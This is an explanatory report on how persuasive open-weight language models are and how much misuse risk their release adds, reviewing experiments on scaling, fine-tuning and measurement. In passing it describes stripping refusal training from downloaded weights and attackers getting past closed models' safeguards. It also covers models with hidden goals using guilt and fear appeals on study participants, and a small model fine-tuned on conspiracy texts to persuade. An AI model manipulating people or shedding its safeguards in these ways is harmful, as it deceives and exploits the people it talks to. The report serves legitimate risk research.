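# Persuasive capability of open-weight language models and the misuse risks it creates

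## What open-weight models are and who can run them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer sets by training it on text. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or most of OpenAI's GPT models, stays on computers its developer controls, and users can reach it only through an app or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests).

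Both open-weight and closed models can write arguments and hold conversations that change people's minds, and a health campaign can use that ability as easily as a fraudster can. The questions about open-weight models are how persuasive they are and how much publishing their weights adds to the harm that fraudsters, propagandists and extremist recruiters could already do with closed models and older tools.

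### What a download contains

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all of them are weights, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. Someone who downloads a model with 8 billion parameters, usually written 8B, essentially gets a file of 8 billion numbers and a short description of how to combine them.

The developer arrives at those numbers through pre-training, a long run in which the model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The usual rule of thumb is about six operations per parameter for every fragment of text, so an 8B model trained on 15 trillion fragments takes roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Larger open models take more. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on AI, estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times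 as much.

After pre-training alone, the 8B model can continue a passage but is poor at conversation. Post-training, a further and much cheaper stage, teaches it to answer questions, keep to a certain tone and decline some requests. Fine-tuning is post-training on a chosen set of examples, and anyone who has the weights can do it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions medical note-taking, legal drafting and under-resourced minority languages as typical purposes, but the same procedure also works on a collection of sales pitches.

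Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, which somewhat reduces accuracy. The 8B model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which an ordinary laptop can hold in memory.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert reserves that term for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction matters much less for misuse than for researchers who want to reproduce a model, since the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune a model.

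### What a developer gives up on release

If someone asks a closed model for help writing messages that will trick pensioners out of their savings, the request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can log it and run a classifier on it (a second program that flags suspicious text). The model may refuse, and if the requests continue, the developer can suspend the account. When outsiders find a way around the safeguards, the developer can change the model for every user at once or withdraw it. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but they run it on their own machines, where they can inspect the customer's training examples.

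When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, which is called self-hosting, the developer cannot see the requests and has no account to suspend. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. That leaves the safeguards the developer trained into the weights, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which a person who has the weights can often remove with further training.

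Most of the safety measures that the Chinese company Z.ai described for its model GLM-5.3 do not come with the downloadable weights. Z.ai launched the model in August 2026 as a subscription service and delayed releasing the weights, which are now public. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, called it the first case they knew of in which a Chinese lab publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying an open release. In an article on the model's cyber-defence abilities, ChinaTechNews (2026) reports that the company described systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training that makes it reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers and protect only its own service, so of these measures, the downloaded model includes only the refusal training.

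Release is also irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has saved or posted elsewhere. Corrections have the same problem in reverse. A developer can publish a safer version, and users who prefer the old one will keep it. (Theft would put a closed model in much the same position. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case.)

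The benefits of openness come from the same loss of control. A clinic can run a model without sending patient records to anyone. A business can build on a model that its supplier cannot later alter or discontinue, and safety researchers can study the weights directly, as AISI's staff do. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Any measure that let developers see what users do again would also take away some of these benefits.

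### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models are still the most capable, and the size of their lead determines how long a new ability stays behind a developer's controls. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lead in days using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model scored 368.

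A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the true frontier.

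Averaging over many tests, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months from January to May 2026. The lag looks longer in cybersecurity, the area of misuse for which regular estimates exist. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, a few months before and estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

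Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, so the public benchmarks may understate the gap. Nearly all of these results fall within the range of three to twelve months that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than a hundred contributors.

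None of these figures measures persuasion. AISI warns that its cyber results do not support conclusions about other abilities, and the same caution applies to general scores based largely on reasoning, coding and knowledge. Only experiments on people can show whether a model six months behind at breaking into computer networks is just as far behind at persuasion, or hardly behind at all.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eleven times its figure for Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. If the estimates are roughly right, a rule based on training compute could treat these two models very differently despite their similar scores.

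### Servers, laptops and phones

The models that lag by three to seven months are very large. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz. Many of these models use only a fraction of their parameters to produce each fragment of text; Ergo uses 55 billion. This reduces computation, but the machine still has to keep all the parameters accessible. Even at 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 375 gigabytes, more than ten times the memory of a typical laptop.

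Running a large open-weight model at a useful speed takes a server with several specialised chips. Few individuals own one, but many can rent one from a cloud company and run downloaded weights on it. The cloud company has a record of the customer, but the model's developer does not see who is using the model or how.

Smaller models can run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI found in an August 2025 analysis, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that a single top-end gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models of up to about 40 billion parameters, and that these matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier on standard benchmarks. Epoch cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of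 2024, but the comparison shown is a coding test, which is weak evidence of how well the model talks to people.

The 8B model is at this small end. A person can run it without an account and, after downloading it, without an internet connection. The ability of models this size probably matters more than Kimi's 93 days for misuse by people who have little money and want to hide what they are doing.

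### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The research often uses the terms persuasion, manipulation and deception, whose meanings overlap. Bengio and Clare's glossary defines persuasion as using communication to change someone's beliefs without force or coercion. This includes rational argument, emotional appeals and appeals to authority. Manipulation means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or understanding, to achieve a goal. Deception means systematically inducing false beliefs to achieve a goal.

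A chatbot persuades by honest argument when it explains to a believer in a September 11 conspiracy theory that steel loses about half its strength well below its melting point, and most people would welcome the result. An email that poses as an invitation to a research project to steal a password deceives its recipient. A companion app that plays on a lonely user's attachment to keep the conversation going may manipulate that user without saying anything false.

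Real cases are harder to sort because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Experiments usually measure how far people's agreement with a statement shifts, which does not show whether true or invented arguments caused the shift. It is also unclear whether models are as good at instilling false beliefs as true ones. A large effect in an experiment is therefore evidence that a model can change opinions, but how much damage it could do also depends on who is using it, what they want people to believe, and whether they can get anyone to listen.

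A developer who wants to catch manipulative output has to decide what counts as manipulation, which is hard, and then has to see the output. When users run an open-weight model on their own hardware, the developer cannot see its output.

### The harm that release adds

The standard question about releasing a model is how much marginal risk it creates, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. A propagandist without an open-weight model can still use human writers or closed models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts can bypass closed models' safeguards about half the time. If someone can get the same propaganda from a closed model with little effort, an open one adds less risk than its raw ability suggests. But it still offers privacy, freedom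 from suspension, and the option of fine-tuning for a purpose that no company would accept.

Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose five successive open models each make a scam slightly cheaper to run. Each release adds little risk compared with the model before it, so a developer could reasonably call each one acceptable, but the fifth may add a good deal compared with a world with no open models. Bengio and Clare warn of this kind of accumulation in their 2026 report. Irreversibility makes it worse, because earlier models remain in circulation and become part of the baseline for the next decision.

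## How experiments measure persuasion

Researchers usually measure a language model's persuasiveness with a randomised survey experiment, using much the same steps for open and closed models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical procedure in three such experiments on a total of 76,977 British adults.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant passed a short writing test, received one political issue and rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned participants to either a model that argued for a fixed position or a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the model group's average final agreement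 minus the control group's.

Random assignment matters because people who would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot probably differ from people who would not. In large groups, chance spreads these differences evenly, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between the groups. The control group also shows how far opinions drift without any persuasion. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuaded group ends at 59 and the control group at 51, the effect is 8 points, because 1 point of the persuaded group's 9-point rise is drift.

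An average effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one person in five moved by 40. It does not mean that 8% of people changed sides. Some studies count those changes directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, counted how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale and reported the result as an odds ratio. If 20% of a control group and 33% of a group exposed to persuasion cross the midpoint, the odds are one to four and one to two. The odds ratio is then 2, although the share of people who crossed is only about two thirds higher in the second group.

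### Effect sizes and uncertainty

A 95% confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave elite competitive debaters about eight hours of coaching. They found that the debaters became 1.0 point more persuasive, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The interval includes zero, so the gain is not statistically significant. But it also includes a gain of 2.5 points, nearly a third of the debaters' original effect, so the result does not show that coaching does nothing.

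Studies with other scales often report a standardised effect. The most common one, Cohen's d, is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread. With a standard deviation of 25 points, an 8-point effect gives a d of 0.32. With a standard deviation of 16, the same effect gives a d of 0.5. Two studies can therefore report different values of d for the same change in opinion.

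Headlines tend to use relative figures. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to argue with facts and evidence, and others only to be as persuasive as possible. The first group moved opinion by 10.60 points and the second by 8.34. The difference of 2.26 points is 27% of 8.34, so the first group can be described as "27% more persuasive". That figure is correct, but an increase from 1.00 to 1.27 points is also 27%, and hardly anyone would care about a difference that small. A hasty reader may also think that opinion moved by 27 points.

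Relative figures are especially unreliable when the denominator is uncertain. In a fundraising experiment in the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to charity. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and one with a professional fundraiser by 6.6 pence, so the AI was "more than 3x" as effective. But the interval for the fundraisers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so even if the AI's figure were exact, the ratio could be anywhere from just under 2 to 14. The absolute difference is much more precise, at 14.7 pence with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

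### How many people an experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will give a significant result if the true effect has a certain size. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the effect to detect. The 1.96 comes from using a 5% significance test and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power. With an illustrative standard deviation of 25, detecting a 1-point effect takes about 9,800 people per group. Detecting 3 points takes about 1,100, because an effect three times as large needs only a ninth of the people.

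Asking people for their opinions beforehand reduces the number of participants an experiment needs. Most of the variation in people's final answers existed before anyone tried to persuade them, and the analysis can subtract the part that their earlier answers predict. This multiplies the required number of participants by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between earlier and final answers. If r is 0.8, the 9,800 falls to about 3,500 and the 1,100 to about 390.

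Sample size matters for open-weight models because the interesting comparisons are between persuaders. It is fairly easy to show that an 8B model persuades better than no conversation at all, but showing that it is within a point or two of a frontier model takes thousands of people for each model. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports an experiment on 171 people, including 32 who discussed set topics in text and 24 who spoke aloud. All the persuasive conversations beat the control conversations. But with a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between text and speech only if the true difference were at least about 19 points, or about 11 after adjusting for participants' earlier answers.

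### Opinions, ratings and actions

The easiest way to measure persuasion is to ask people how convincing a text seems. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) treats such ratings as a proxy, since a reader can admire an argument and keep the same opinion. Ratings and actual persuasion can also respond differently to the same change. In one study the survey describes, telling people that an AI had written some advice lowered their view of the adviser's competence but not their willingness to follow the advice.

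Attitude change is useful evidence of persuasion, but fraudsters and recruiters need people to act, by sending money or joining a group. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and submitted the form. Compared with a neutral chat, persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

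The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. With so few data points, a fairly strong relationship is still possible. By the usual formula, the interval around 0.18 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Arguing with information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the techniques. An experiment on opinions is therefore weak evidence about which model would be most effective for scams.

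Most studies measure opinion only once, within minutes of the persuasion. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked with AIs, debaters and fundraisers about politics. Among those who replied, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. An effect that fades within months could still help a propagandist win votes shortly before an election.

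### The choice of comparison

Comparing participants with a control group that receives nothing measures the total effect of the conversation, including any effect of spending ten minutes with a friendly chatbot. To exclude that effect, the experiments with debaters and with petitions had their control groups chat with a chatbot about a neutral, non-political topic.

Akbulut and colleagues set a harder test by giving their control group information cards that favoured one side, so the results show what a conversation adds to slanted reading. In the health task, people who talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. The model may still have persuaded some of the people who talked to it, since the cards were persuasive too.

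Claims that AI is "more persuasive than humans" depend on which humans it is compared with. Relative to a neutral chat, ordinary Prolific workers moved opinion by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3, so the AI led the workers by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6. Both groups had to type their arguments live, and the website blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the human persuaders. Troll farm staff, by contrast, can paste in prepared answers. Estimating marginal risk would require comparing an open-weight model with such staff or with a closed model.

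### What a paid survey can miss

Participants in these experiments were paid to pay attention. The political conversations with AIs and human experts lasted a median of 14 minutes, while a stranger on social media may give a propaganda account only a few seconds. The experiments therefore measure persuasion among people who are already listening. Getting people to listen is a separate problem that could easily matter more.

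Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness or inattention alone could hardly produce effects that last for months. This is a good argument for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it is much weaker for the other 11, some of which may have been real changes of mind that faded and some of which may never have been real. Comparisons between two persuaders are safer, because participants in both groups have much the same reason to please the researchers. Measuring real donations and signatures also helps, because participants have to give money or sign their names.

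Dropout can undo the benefits of randomisation. If a pushy chatbot irritates people into leaving, those who stay will look unusually easy to persuade. In the four 2026 experiments with human experts, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left before giving a final answer, and in two of the experiments the rate differed between groups. The researchers checked how much this could have biased the results by using Lee bounds, which assume a near-worst case. If one group keeps 97% of its members and the other 95%, the analyst removes about 2% of the fuller group, choosing those whose answers most favour the result, and recalculates. The AI's lead over humans was still above zero after this adjustment.

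The choice of issues also affects the size of the effect. Someone who already agrees at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5, so researchers often pick issues on which the public starts out near the middle. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for the first ten issues in their 2025 study. This makes differences easier to see, but the results may not carry over to beliefs that people hold firmly or have never thought about. Results also don't always carry over between countries. In the DeepMind study, results differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States.

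Ethics sets the firmest limit. Researchers cannot ethically try to talk random people into emptying their savings or joining a terrorist group, so Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds and food supplements that their model promoted, and told participants the truth at the end. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) notes the severe ethical concerns over an undisclosed persuasion study on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, even though that study avoided extremism and incitement to crime. Ethics can also limit data sharing. AISI's policy prevented the 2026 team from releasing most of its transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train a more persuasive model.

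### Substitutes for a human audience

Experiments on people are expensive and some would be unethical, so researchers often use a language model as the listener instead. A simulated listener does not tire and cannot be harmed, but the results are useful only if it responds to arguments as people do.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether language models are persuaded by the same replies as people. They used real posts from ChangeMyView, where users mark the replies that changed their minds. They formed 3,016 pairs, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post, and asked eight models to play the original poster. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. This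 is a poor result, even though perfect agreement was probably out of reach because a poster may not have read every reply.

The models also erred in different directions. GLM-4.7 rejected many replies that had persuaded people, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many that had not, so the same persuader could look weak or strong depending on which model played the listener. Averaging several models may not help much, because they agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

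Simulations can also look realistic and still misestimate the effect of persuasion. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models imitate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did. But their estimates of how much each message changed the answers were off by about 9 points on average, twice the regressions' error and as large as many of the effects in this field. Errors were largest for behaviour, apparently because the models overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in the simulation. The three models were small and already dated, so newer ones may do better.

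Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report that their system predicted the outcomes of 276 published economics experiments with 78% accuracy. However, its training data may have included some of the published results, and it did worse on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are closer to the subjects of propaganda. Results also vary between simulators. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that real users objected 20.5% of the time after a chatbot challenged their position and 8.2% of the time after it agreed with them. One simulated user objected 27.1% of the time in both cases, while three others responded much more like real people, so researchers need to check each simulator they use against human data.

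When researchers use a language model to simulate a listener, they may be able to improve the simulation by telling the model how to reason. Suppose a juror thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, then hears testimony that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, raises the chance of guilt to 80%. People often react less than that. The economist Grether modeled this by raising the strength of the evidence to a power β. With β at 0.5, the testimony counts as only twice as likely if the defendant is guilty, which gives 67%. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, found that large models roughly follow Bayes' rule by default and can follow rules like Grether's when told to, while small models struggle without further training. Researchers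 could use such rules to test a persuader on many kinds of simulated listener, but they would still need data from people to know which kinds are common.

A model can also act as a judge, scoring how persuasive a text is rather than simulating a reader being persuaded. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judge agreed with the majority of human raters 72% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other only 56% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's opinion. Experts can disagree just as much. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates picked the same argument as more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs. The model judges consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither graduate did.

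Even when judges agree on which text sounds better, that text may not be the one that changes more minds. Earlier work gave mixed results. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, cite a study in which model and human judgements of persuasiveness were fairly well correlated, whereas Noels and colleagues cite one in which model scores tracked actual attitude change poorly. They also describe an exception in debt collection, where a scoring model trained on whether people had repaid their debts closely matched expert ratings. This suggests that judges improve when they learn from what people did.

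Other tests measure only whether a model is willing to persuade, as the Attempt to Persuade Eval by Kowal and colleagues does for harmful topics. These tests can cover subjects that no ethics board would allow in an experiment on people, and they give some evidence about a model's safeguards, but they don't measure whether its arguments would work. The DeepMind study shows that how often a model tries to manipulate people can be a poor guide to how often it succeeds. In its conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to guilt or fear, when the researchers had told it to use them, and 8.8% when they had only given it a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to act.

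## Experiments with a single written message

In the simplest persuasion experiments, people read one short text and then give their opinion. They cannot reply, so researchers can prepare every text in advance and compare many more models than they could in live conversations. The design resembles the way much written propaganda reaches people, through one-way messages such as emails, adverts and social media posts.

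### Size and diminishing returns

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 open-weight models from five families, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and two closed frontier models of early 2024, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American political issues, including border restrictions, assisted suicide and the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 US adults to read one of these messages (about 75%), a message by a human writer (about 5%) or nothing (about 20%). Everyone then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100.

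A message from a model of average size in the sample moved opinion by 5.77 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.07 to 7.48. Larger models did better, and the gain followed a logarithmic curve:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(larger size ÷ smaller size)

Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9. The gain from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters is the same as from 10 billion to 100 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters.

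A logarithmic curve flattens but never stops rising, so it cannot by itself show that persuasion has a limit. The preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), nevertheless predicted an "imminent ceiling". For the published version, the researchers tried several other curves, and an S-shaped one, which does level off, fitted best. If that curve is right, increasing a model's size from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion would add less than 1 point of persuasion, and increasing it to 30 trillion would add 1.25 points in total. A power law, another common way to describe diminishing returns, would allow a gain of perhaps 5 points. The two curves predicted the results of left-out models almost equally well, with average errors of 1.40 and 1.51, so the experiment gives only modest support for the flatter one. Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling at about 12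 points but warn that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

The top of the curve also depends on two models whose developers have never published their parameter counts. The main analysis assumed 300 billion parameters for each. Unconfirmed reports put GPT-4 at about 1.7 trillion, and if they are right, the curve flattens more sharply.

"Size" here means the number of parameters a model uses for each fragment of text. By that measure, even Amazon's Ergo, at 55 billion, falls within the experiment's range. But the curve compares models from one period, and models of a given size have improved a great deal since. Anthropic found in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) that each new generation of Claude wrote more persuasive arguments than the last, among both its small and large models. This is compatible with a flat curve for size, because generations also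 differ in how developers train them.

### How small models compare with people

Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, both small enough to run on consumer hardware, were about as persuasive as the two closed models and the human writers. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the humans.

The result for any single small model is uncertain. Under the study's assignment rules, each of the 14 smallest models had only about 350 readers, compared with about 2,400 for Claude 3 Opus. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing groups of those sizes will reliably detect only differences of 4 points or more. The logarithmic curve predicts a gap of 4.7 points between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion. Qwen1.5-7B may be unusually persuasive for its size, or its result may be due to chance. The trend across all the models is better evidence, and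 it suggests that a typical 7B model of that period was a few points behind frontier models.

The comparison also used only ten human-written messages, one per issue, which earlier research had found persuasive. Still, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar result. It pooled experiments that compared model-written with human-written messages and found a standardised difference of 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so models probably do better than humans in some settings and worse in others. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), for example, people rated model-written donation appeals as more persuasive than human-written ones (d = 0.23), though this figure reflects ratings of the text, not donations.

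Individual messages differed more in persuasiveness than models did. In the scaling study, the standard deviation was 3.42 points between messages, after accounting for the model and the issue, and 0.98 points between models of the same size. Using a message one standard deviation better than average adds more persuasion than using a model ten times larger. To exploit this, a propagandist would have to identify the more persuasive messages, and model judges are unreliable at picking them.

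### Why larger models did better

Hackenburg and colleagues measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and share of moral and emotional words. None of these significantly predicted which models were persuasive, but a much cruder score did. It gave a message one point each for being legible, staying on the assigned topic, and arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated effect on opinion, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Both closed models scored a perfect 3. After adjustment for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness.

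Suppose every competent message moves readers by 10 points and every botched one has no effect. A small model that botches one message in four will average 7.5 points, even though its other messages are as good as a large model's. If such mistakes explain the advantage of larger models, then making a model larger stops helping once it no longer makes them, and the best models had already reached that point by 2024. Someone could also remove most of a small model's disadvantage by reading its output and discarding the failures.

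The explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they could not randomly assign either size or competence. Some other ability that grows with size, such as choosing better arguments, could explain the larger models' advantage instead. The preprint stated that competence "appears to account for" this advantage, while the published version says only that it may.

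A model fresh from pre-training often fails at this basic level, but a little fine-tuning can fix that. In a pilot with 2,325 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Llama-2-7B separately on three public datasets, using 10,000 examples of ordinary questions and instructions with good responses each time. None of the datasets was about persuasion. The three models did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from one another or from the version that Meta had post-trained extensively. The pilot was too small to rule out differences of a few points, but it suggests that a small model does not need a developer's extensive post-training to be persuasive.

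GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote all the political messages the researchers asked for. This matters for marginal risk because a propagandist in 2024 could have got this kind of text from a closed model without having to trick it.

### Fine-tuning a small model to persuade

None of the models in the scaling study had any training aimed at persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand et al., 2026) tested what such training adds, using a modified 8B model. The study randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. One read neutral text, one read arguments by GPT-4, and the other three each read arguments by a different version of the 8B model. The first version had fine-tuning on conspiracy texts, and the second added fine-tuning on persuasive arguments. The third added preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of arguments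 for the same claim, one of which changed opinions more than the other. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements before and after reading about each.

| Text | Participants | Average change in agreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 156 | 0.056 | 0.153 |
| 8B, conspiracy texts | 164 | 0.103 | 0.251 |
| 8B, with persuasive arguments added | 175 | 0.178 | 0.257 |
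| 8B, with preference optimisation added | 176 | 0.185 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | 0.202 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the change in opinion by 73%, a standardised effect of d = 0.30. With groups of this size, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5, so the gain is probably real but could be small. Dalmiere and colleagues do not state the ends of their rating scale, so the figures cannot be converted into points out of 100. The effect size is also hard to compare with those from other experiments, because averaging each participant's answers over ten issues shrinks the standard deviation.

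Preference optimisation added almost nothing (d = 0.03). The interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, so a modest benefit remains possible, and Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the two versions to be equivalent. Both training stages used the same collection of arguments, so the second may have provided little new information.

The experiment had no group that read arguments by an ordinary 8B model. Training on conspiracy websites may have made the model worse at writing short, relevant arguments, and the persuasive examples, which paired claims with arguments for them, would have given it good practice at this. Some of the 73% could therefore come from the model regaining a skill it had lost. In live conversations, fine-tuning on persuasive examples has not shown a clear benefit.

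Most surprisingly, GPT-4's arguments changed opinions no more than the neutral texts did (d = −0.01), even though the neutral texts were single sentences that merely asserted the claim, such as "The penny should stay in circulation." In the scaling study, a later version of GPT-4 was among the most persuasive models. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found that GPT-4's messages were persuasive, and that tailoring them to the reader made no significant difference. Dalmiere and colleagues tailored all the model-written texts to participants' age, politics and values. This could have backfired, as false personalisation lowered the ratings of model-written appeals in the donation study, but the 8B model's texts were tailored in the same way and still changed opinions.

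Because GPT-4's failure is unexplained, beating it is weak evidence of unusual persuasive power. GPT-4 was also released in 2023 and was far behind the best models by October 2026. The experiment is evidence that fine-tuning can make a small model more persuasive, but it cannot show that such a model matches today's best closed models.

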